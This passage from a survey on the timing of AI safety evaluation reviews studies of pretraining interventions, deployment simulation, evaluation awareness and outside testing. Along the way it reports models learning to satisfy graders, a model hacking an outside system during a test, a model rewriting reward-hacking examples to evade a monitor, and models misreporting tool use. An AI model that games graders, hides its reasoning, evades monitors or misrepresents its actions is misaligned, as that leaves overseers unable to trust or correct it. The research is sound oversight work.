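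However, adding safety material early does not guarantee that its effect will last. Zhao and colleagues also added safety material from two earlier projects, one of them Tice and colleagues' study, before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on general tasks alone, these models complied with 17.3% and 14.5% of harmful requests. A model with no early safety material complied with 13.6% after fine-tuning on its own reasoning and 29.1% after fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. The fine-tuning data therefore mattered at least as much as the early material. Zhao and colleagues added the early material after pretraining, so this was not a full test of safety pretraining.

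Safety measures sometimes work better when they are introduced partway through pretraining than at the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety measures at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. They trained another model only on harmless text. With ordinary text generation, the models that got the measures after 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model trained only on harmless text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting from the beginning worked best only with a generation method that discards risky continuations.

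OpenAI ran the test closest to commercial practice, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, and the results were discouraging. It trained a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, a second copy on documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. The models still differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' questions, though by less than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same, as did all three models on tests of their behavior as agents. OpenAI called the results preliminary. It did no safety training afterwards, and such training might have changed the results.

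Safety training late in development can also have lasting effects. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that late training on realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the subjects it covered, and that the improvements persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. Early and late training also affect each other. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models that were first given different documents about how they should behave could come out with different values even though their later safety training was the same.

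The case for building safety in early is therefore strongest for dangerous knowledge and for models that other people will fine-tune. For a large model that stays on its developer's computers, there is little evidence so far that early safety training survives later reinforcement learning better than a good repair at the end.

### Errors that spread across several models

Some faults lie in the training process and affect every model that goes through it. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed such a fault in 2026. Their models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. If the reasoning affects the model's reward, the model may learn to leave out anything incriminating without changing its behavior. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the programs that assign rewards, but both companies had accidentally exposed it.

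At Anthropic, the error affected about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, mostly in computer use and office work. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found its own error when it ran an automatic detection system it had built on past training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had shown a draft of its findings to Redwood, an AI safety research organisation.

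Stopping the error in future training is much easier than working out how it affected existing models. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on grades, and that a score for how much the reasoning reveals about the model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score again showed no effect. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

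Redwood's reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised, but the evidence could not rule out rare effects. If a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts and the grader marked those attempts down, the model might stop mentioning the wish without losing it, and OpenAI's published tests might not show the change. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed evidence of this kind. Anthropic also did not know whether its error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

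A late repair could also miss the fault's effects on other models. Companies train new models partly on the output of older ones, so a habit of hiding things could pass to models whose own training didn't contain the error. This is the closest parallel in AI to a wrong sentence in a software specification that leads to hundreds of lines of wrong code. An automated scan before the first affected training run would probably have cost far less than the investigation, and would have left no doubt about later models.

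### Harm before release

In August 2026 OpenAI had to interrupt training to repair its research systems. There had recently been a security incident involving its AI systems and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Right after the incident, the company stopped running models in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. On August 18 the largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still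 on hold.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI would have had to pay for stronger isolation and monitoring even if it had acted earlier. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. But the investigation and much of the standstill resulted from finding the weaknesses through an incident.

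The incident also shows why a final check before release can come too late. OpenAI had monitored its most important reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of leading models, but not all the training and testing in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools once a model is as capable as its Sol model. Meta had a similar problem. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on US Representative Ted Lieu's website, a model that Meta was still developing hacked another organisation's system during a test, after an outside testing company's configuration error let the model reach the internet.

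Checks for harm of this kind need to happen before a capable model first gets tools and a possible route to the outside world. It may get these during reinforcement learning or in an early test of its abilities. Anthropic's 24-hour review before wide internal use comes well before public release, but it may still be too late. Before the new model exists, developers can use older models to look for ways out of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

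## How far an early result predicts the finished model

An early check is useful only to the extent that its result holds for the finished model. Researchers call this *predictive validity*. Tests on small models can predict some aspects of ability surprisingly well, such as which of two training datasets will produce the better model. There is much less evidence that tests on early versions predict how the finished model will behave. Behavior can change with later training, new tools, or the developer's response to the early result.

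### Why validity can matter more than the number of tests

Drug companies screen large numbers of molecules with cheap laboratory tests, then test the most promising ones in animals and then in patients. Screening has become far cheaper, and DNA sequencing, which helps researchers choose what a drug should act on, is over a billion times faster than in the 1970s. Yet the cost of each new drug rose almost 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) suggests that the early tests had become worse at predicting what happens in patients, and that even a small drop in their predictive accuracy could cancel a huge gain in speed.

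Here, a test is valid if it ranks candidates in nearly the same order as a later, more definitive measure would. A correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Validity is different from reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result when repeated. Adding questions can make a test more reliable, but it doesn't make the test more valid.

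In their model, each candidate has a score *Y* on the early test and a score *R* for its true performance. Both scores follow a bell curve, with a correlation of *ρ* between them. The company takes a candidate forward if *Y* reaches a threshold *y*ₜ, and the candidate is truly good if *R* reaches a threshold *r*ₜ. The share of the company's picks that are good is then

P(*Y* ≥ *y*ₜ and *R* ≥ *r*ₜ) ÷ P(*Y* ≥ *y*ₜ)

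A company that screens more candidates can set a stricter threshold and still have at least one that passes, so a higher *y*ₜ also represents more screening.

Suppose 1% of candidates are good, the correlation is 0.4, and the company takes forward the best one in 10,000. By this formula, about 21% of its picks will be good. If it screens ten times as many candidates and takes the best one in 100,000, about 28% will be good. If it screens the original number but uses a test with a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 35%.

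Scannell and Bosley found that, across much of the range they examined, adding 0.1 to the correlation did more good than screening ten times as many candidates. They think most people in drug discovery would consider the first change small, if they could measure it at all, and the second large. When the correlation was very low, extra screening hardly helped.

They also simulated several tests in a row, where a tenth of the candidates were good and each test was set to pass the top tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 found one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 found one for every 70.

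These results come from a simulation and depend on good candidates being rare. The figures for several tests also don't carry over directly to AI safety. A drug has to pass every screen, so each weak screen rejects some good drugs. But a developer needs only one check to reveal a fault in an AI model, so adding a weak check can still help, though it also produces more false alarms. The point about a single test does carry over. If scores on a checkpoint barely correlate with the finished model's behaviour, using ten times as many questions will measure the checkpoint more precisely but hardly improve the prediction of how the finished model will behave.

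The drug model also shows how an organisation can overrate its early tests. A company usually compares a laboratory test with the next stage, such as animal studies, because results from patients arrive much later. The two can agree closely even if neither predicts what happens in patients. Similarly, an early benchmark score may predict the finished model's benchmark score without predicting how the model behaves in use.

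### Predicting ability from small models

Developers can't afford to pretrain a large model on every dataset they are considering, so they train a small model on each and compare the results. The evidence on how well early results predict later ones is strongest for this practice, though results from small models may not hold for large ones.

One reason early results can mislead is that a model fresh from pretraining has only learned to continue text. It may know something about a problem and still fail a test that scores only the final answer. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Larger models' scores rose steadily with more training data, but the scores of a model with one billion weights were noisy and trended downward. A developer who relied on the small model might have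 concluded that more data made models worse at mathematics.

Koh and colleagues got a better signal from small models by testing them on solutions written by a much stronger model. They calculated how much probability the small model gave to each successive piece of text, with more weight on the pieces that mattered to the solution. Predictions were worse when the solutions contained stock phrases such as "Final Answer:", which are rare in pretraining data.

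They then used models of 4 million to 98 million weights to rank 25 datasets, and checked the ranking against models of 1.2 billion weights. Their method put 80.8% of dataset pairs in the right order. The best alternative needed at least 100 times as much computing power to do equally well. They had to leave out some harder tests, including MATH500, because the results were too noisy at this scale.

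Other work supports using tiny models to rank datasets. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier project, DataDecide, in which similar probability measures predicted how datasets would rank for models with one billion weights, using 0.01% of the computing power. Ranking is easier than predicting scores because a method can get every score wrong and still put the datasets in the right order.

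Predictions of actual task performance are less dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from a 2024 study of how performance changes as models get better at predicting text. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small choices in the set-up also affected the results. For one task, measuring prediction error on computer code instead of web text reversed which dataset looked better.

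A small model can also lack an ability that the finished model will have. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, models do no better than chance until developers train them with a lot of computing power. It recommends choosing benchmarks by their signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the differences between models with the random variation in their scores. This helps developers avoid tests that are useless at small scale, but it doesn't let them measure an ability that the small model lacks.

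A small model's early safety results can be a poor guide to the finished model because many dangerous actions take skill. A small model that can't write a working exploit will pass a hacking test, even if the same training data might teach a larger model to write one. The test's format can also make forecasting harder. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), one prominent forecasting method works for multiple-choice questions, but nobody has shown clearly how to extend it to tests in which models write code or free-form answers. Safety testers often need to know what a model will write or do, so they can't assume the method will work for them.

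### What later training changes

Later training adds abilities that a pretraining checkpoint can't show. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could handle much longer mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Models learn much of this extended reasoning in reinforcement learning, so a test on a pretraining checkpoint would probably miss a large part of what the finished model can do. Developers can allow for this with a safety margin, but they first need a rough estimate of how much ability later training will add.

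Koh and colleagues' method still predicted well after a little later training. They briefly fine-tuned models with 13 billion weights, then tried to predict the fine-tuned models' scores from models with one billion. Their measurement again did better than six alternatives. Across this and their other experiments with large models, its predictions were off by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 points. This is encouraging, but a single pass of fine-tuning changes a model far less than months of commercial post-training.

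Post-training also changes how models behave. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares the behaviour of models, before and after post-training, with that of people in psychology experiments. Post-training made models less like people in every type of experiment, and most of all in those on reasoning and language. Base models became more human-like in newer generations, but the gap between them and their post-trained versions widened. The study didn't measure safety, and a model that reasons better than people would count as less human-like. Still, the results suggest that a base model may be becoming a worse guide to how the finished assistant behaves.

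Later training doesn't always undo earlier training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models trained first for safety and then for helpfulness. The second stage changed them much less than the first, and they stayed safer than models trained only for helpfulness. Models trained in the reverse order ended up much like those trained only for safety. A good early result may therefore hold if later training is mild, though the experiment can't show whether it would survive a long run of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks.

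Safety can also fluctuate within a single stage of training. *SafeBranch* (2026) trained agents that act in simulated physical environments and scored successive checkpoints on 32 tasks. With one method, safety dipped at step 70 and reached its best level at step 90. With another, safety was best at step 30, and the agents' success at their tasks had dropped to 31% by step 150. Some of the movement may be chance, because each task accounts for about three percentage points of the safety score and the paper reports only one run of each method. Even so, a developer who tested the first method only at step 70 would have been misled about where it was heading.

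More frequent measurement would help, and it may not be expensive. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) presents an alarm that monitors a model's internal activity for signs of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. The researchers built the alarm using one test of bad behaviour, then compared its readings with results from a separate set of 140 prompts. On 468 checkpoints they had set aside, the readings accounted for about 83% of the variation in how far safety had dropped, and the alarm's classification of a checkpoint as dangerous or not matched the prompt results in 96.4% of cases.

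This makes the alarm a good substitute for running the prompts on the same checkpoint. But it isn't a forecast, because the researchers compared each reading with the model's behaviour at that moment, not after further training. A developer could use such an alarm throughout a run and still not know what the next stage will do to the model.

### Predicting conduct in use

The most direct evidence on predicting a model's behaviour comes from late in development. OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave, then compares the estimate with what happens after release. Williams and colleagues did this for 20 types of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI says the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

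That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model, so even a crude method would get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their method with assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Their method was closer for 11 of the 20 types and no better overall. It was more useful when rates had changed, which is mainly what a developer needs warning of. Of the 11 types whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. It also predicted the direction of such changes correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases over several releases, whereas OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

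The biggest error, on "calculator hacking", shows why it matters that tools come late. OpenAI uses this term for a model using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on replays of its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the test environment. They concluded that the environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

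OpenAI later used 120,000 records of work by its staff's agents to improve its simulation of the tools that coding agents use, in which another AI model generates the tools' responses. When OpenAI gave that model the relevant code and a database of past tool responses, a judge mistook the simulated work for real work in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. An early checkpoint that hasn't yet learned to use these tools, or that testers run without them, would presumably predict much less accurately than the finished models in this study did.

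Rare behaviour needs a different approach, because a sample may contain no examples of it. A model gives varying answers to the same question, so a request for instructions to make a poison might fail 999 times and succeed once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability *p* that each question produces the harmful answer, and look at the questions with the highest probabilities.

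The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. The highest score in a set of questions tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst question would be in a much larger set. In forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the estimates for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

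A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but a company that saw no failures in 900 attempts would otherwise have little basis for estimating the risk. The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. In the main test, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. These forecasts assume that later questions resemble the earlier ones and that the model doesn't change. A developer can therefore use them to estimate what a given checkpoint would do if far more people used it, but not what the next checkpoint will do.

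### Mythos 5's growing awareness of being graded

A model may also learn during training that something is scoring its work. Anthropic found evidence of this in coding tasks used to train Claude Mythos 5. The model rarely mentioned a grader in its text, so researchers looked for the idea in its internal activity.

For each attempt at a task, they used a natural language autoencoder to translate the model's internal activity into words at 50 random points in its output. A Claude model then classified the translations by whether they showed awareness of a grader. It labeled that awareness "nominal" if the model being tested only recognized that a grader exists, and "exploitative" if it considered how to satisfy the grader. A separate monitor checked the tested model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task.

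Anthropic applied these measures to successive snapshots and found that nominal awareness, exploitative awareness and the monitor's alarms all became more common as training went on, mostly in tasks where it saw a high risk that the model would exploit its grader. Anthropic graphs the increase without giving percentages, but notes that nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. The monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer attempts, so a developer relying on it alone would have seen much less of the problem.

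The measurements rely on a translation tool that sometimes outputs false details, although a second way of reading the model's internal activity gave broadly similar results for which tasks produced the most awareness. The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic studied also differed somewhat from the final model, and Anthropic isn't confident that the final model developed in the same way.

To see whether the model's awareness of graders affected its behaviour, Anthropic researchers suppressed that awareness inside the model. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it was following instructions. These changes are mostly matters of presentation, and the researchers saw no serious misbehaviour emerge. The model's scores from the graders also fell. In records of the model's real work inside the company, Anthropic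 found little awareness of graders.

The relationship between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use may change during training. A snapshot with no concept of a grader has no basis for behaving differently when one is present. A later snapshot may behave differently, so a developer who has shown that early test results match real behaviour can't assume that later ones will. Some of the apparent improvement between two snapshots could also come from the model learning what graders reward. Finished models can often recognise a safety test, which raises a related concern.

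### When developers act on an early result

Developers use early checks to decide what to change, and those changes can make the early result a poorer predictor of the later one. For example, in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) examined two releases of a large commercial system to see whether the modules (separate parts of the program) with the most faults before release also had the most afterwards. They found almost the reverse, as nearly all the faults that testers detected before release were in modules that showed almost none in operation.

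*What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a 1999 summary of the study, offers the explanation that a high count of early faults probably meant people had tested a module thoroughly, not that they had built it badly. This is plausible, but the researchers had no data on how much testing each module received.

Menzies and colleagues cite the finding as an example of a software truism that failed when somebody checked it. However, two later studies of telecommunications software, the first by Andersson and Runeson, contradict it. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, set out the results of all three:

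| Study | What counted as "after release" | Share of early faults in modules with no later faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | Tests at the customer's site and the first year of use | 93% and 77% |
| Andersson and Runeson | Tests at the customer's site and the first months of use | 36%, 29% and 13% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | Tests at the customer's site only | 26%, 10%, 3%, 25% and 2% |

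Each percentage covers one release or project. The third study left out faults from actual use, but including them could not have raised its low percentages, because it could only have reduced the number of modules with no late faults.

On balance, modules with many early faults tend to have more faults later, but how well the early count predicts the later one varies a great deal. In the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, the correlation between faults before and after release ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The correlation between two neighbouring stages of testing was never below 0.82. They also mention a project in which the modules that had looked healthy in testing contained 94.4% of the faults found in the field. The same team's next project didn't repeat the pattern, and the researchers involved attributed this to differences in the effort spent on reviewing and testing.

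AI developers could misread their own records in the same way. If reviewers find 50 faults in one group of training tasks and two in another, the second group may be cleaner, or nobody may have looked at it closely. Once the reviewers have repaired the 50 faults, the first group could easily be the safer of the two. A count of early faults is therefore hard to interpret without a record of how thoroughly reviewers searched and what the developer did next.

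Acting on a check can also make it less reliable, as when developers repair a fault by training the model on the scenarios that exposed it. Choosing a model by its test score can have the same effect, even without training on the test. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that each behave safely half the time, and picks the one that does best on 32 tasks. By luck alone, the winner will score about 64% on average. On 32 new tasks, it would average about 50%.

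Repeated feedback makes the effect stronger. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of cheating so that the monitor that looks for reward hacking during training would be less likely to notice them. With a single attempt, the model made the examples harder to detect, but all of them still set off the monitor often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model got up to 50 attempts per example and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the examples fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second version an unrealistically hard test, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. But the result gives some idea of how well a monitor would work for a company that did.

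The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of the training process. Anthropic uses "canary strings", distinctive markers that make a document easy to find and remove, to exclude public alignment tests from its training data. It also says it built no close copies of its alignment tests for training. It developed the tasks meant to correct Mythos Preview's behaviour without checking progress against any of its evaluations.

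Keeping a test out of training protects it only partly. Anthropic doesn't train directly on the results of its audits and monitors, but it acts on them, so they still influence training indirectly. Each decision based on a held-out test makes the test less independent, and a developer who consults it after every small change has in effect made it part of training. A test used at every checkpoint is therefore a poor basis for the final release decision. Companies with many users have an advantage because they can draw new tests from recent conversations that they haven't yet used to adjust the model.

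## How far a late test reflects real use

The case for late checks depends on a test of the finished model showing how it will behave once people use it. But such a test can still use unrealistic prompts, leave out tools, or end too soon. OpenAI has come fairly close to real conditions for ordinary chat by replaying old conversations. Tests of long tasks that a model does on its own are much less realistic, and in 2026 some serious failures were discovered only when a company's own staff used the model.

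The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the difference between test results and real-world performance the *evaluation gap*. One cause is that many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, as when a model uses a shortcut to pick the right answer from a list. Benchmarks can also miss bad behaviour. In one study, models fine-tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also can't anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, some safety training stops working when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense.

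### Artificial prompts and missing tools

Testers often choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. They are useful for checking whether a new model still fails in familiar ways, but they can be a poor guide to how often it will fail in use. Williams and colleagues found that the GPT-5 models never failed the prompts about extremism, yet the rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 messages between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 messages.

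Many products also wrap the model in a *scaffold*, software that lets it work in several steps or split a task among copies of itself. Most safety benchmarks test the model without one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six leading models to questions on bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Two scaffolds barely changed the average safety score, but the third lowered it by 7.3 percentage points.

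This third scaffold divides each question among several copies of the model and usually dropped the list of possible answers, so the copies treated a multiple-choice question as an open one. Gringras compared the two formats directly and found that switching between them could change a score by about 5 to 20 points. Open questions made the models look less biased and much less prone to flattery. Gringras attributes these gaps to the method of measurement, so the models may have been equally safe in both formats. A program reads the answer to a multiple-choice question, while another AI model has to judge the answer to an open one.

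The averages also hid large differences between models. On the flattery questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't test the bare model and apply a standard correction, but has to test it with the scaffold customers will use. The study is limited because it didn't cover dangerous abilities and because Claude Opus 4.6 built much of the test software. But if scores for something as well studied as bias depend on the format of the question, scores for rarer and more serious behaviour may too.

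### Models that recognise a test

Finished models can often tell a test from real use, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, each company's newest did better than its older ones.

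OpenAI's usual tests were even easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it often cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

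These figures show how well models can recognise a test when asked, but models may not consider the question unprompted. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it believed it was in an alignment test. Such signs appeared in 26.8% of attempts at tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, and in 0.018% of real conversations. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

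Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes what the model does. The model might behave better because someone is watching, worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, or no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, reports that a model's ability to detect a test can be a poor guide to whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic saw no serious misbehaviour when it suppressed Mythos 5's awareness of graders. But a test can become useless even if evaluators only suspect that the model is acting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

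### Outside testers' time and access

Outside testers usually get a model late and only briefly. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. In that week it ran its knowledge tests on the later checkpoint, and three experts spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints. On three tests of practical laboratory knowledge, the model outscored every human specialist who had taken them.

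SecureBio learned less about how the product would respond to dangerous requests. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the assessment, which makes sense for measuring ability. The checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's figure included its filters, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about refusals after release. It also did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. On some agent tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio couldn't tell how capable it was. Some refusals still contained part of the answer, so counting refusals alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

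Outside testers commonly get about a week to evaluate a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that this was the case for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers mostly reuse existing tests and find the obvious problems. They can rarely design new tests, build a suitable scaffold or repeat a test that went wrong.

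Testers who start early have more time, but they may be studying a version that nobody will use, because a model can change a good deal in the last 20 business days before release. Developers face the same trade-off over a longer period. Charnock and colleagues suggest that better access can partly make up for having less time. For example, testers who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers need fewer samples to get a precise result. Testers could also get a version without refusal training, which would have helped with the tasks that GPT-5.5 refused.

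Some testers now want to work inside the companies throughout development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the security incident involving OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier. Testers also can't tell from the finished model whether a company's monitors cover all its internal use.

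In September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of the four, complained that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot. Apollo said it might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. It is too early to say whether evaluators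 with this access will find problems that they would miss in a week with the final model.

### How OpenAI simulates a release

OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model is called *deployment simulation*. In full, it has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
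2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions close to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. OpenAI adds any important new kinds to its list, then fixes a set of grading instructions for each kind and counts how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders assess real conversations, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecast.

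The fifth step is valuable because it gives the company a regular check on its own test.

Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, its coding agent and conversations with attached files. The main results therefore apply to ordinary chat and provide little evidence about long tasks done by agents.

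The researchers publicly registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results that would test the forecasts. Afterwards they corrected two errors that had made the method look better than it was. The published forecasts for GPT-5.4 were therefore made without knowledge of the results but were not complete before release, and those for earlier models were retrospective.

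The median error was a factor of 1.5, but OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times as large. Four of the 20 categories show why the method did no better overall for GPT-5.4 than simply assuming the rates from GPT-5.2. The figures are cases per 100,000 messages:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
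| Content on violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which would have been a useful warning. But for invented facts, the old rate was a much better guide than the simulation. The simulation also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model passes off calculations as searches, would almost disappear, when it actually became about three times as common.

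The method also had a success with calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit found it when the researchers later simulated that release. OpenAI knows of no other new kind of misalignment that appeared in ChatGPT during the period. A single success with a fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would catch others. The two results also show that a test can detect a behaviour and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it is.

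Real rates are hard to predict partly because they change over time. The typical rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, and conversations from the last few weeks might give better forecasts than a longer sample.

### What the simulation cannot see

The greatest weakness of a simulation is that it can miss rare, severe events. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. If people had a hundred million conversations a day with the model, the failure would happen about ten times a day. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming and tests aimed at particular dangers. These are less realistic but can focus on the situations where a catastrophe is most likely.

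The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. But people make new requests of a more capable model, and new tools make new kinds of failure possible. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work for a model with a sudden jump in capabilities. Old conversations are least useful for testing such a model, even though that is when safety testing matters most.

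The graders may also miss some misbehaviour. They often rely on the model's written reasoning to identify deception, so they might not detect it if a model learned to keep its intentions out of that reasoning.

The simulation seems to avoid the obvious signs of a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. In a real forecast, a different model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect this. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style affected how test-like a conversation seemed even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. The clearest differences were between companies, so the effect may be smaller when OpenAI uses a new model to replay conversations from its previous one.

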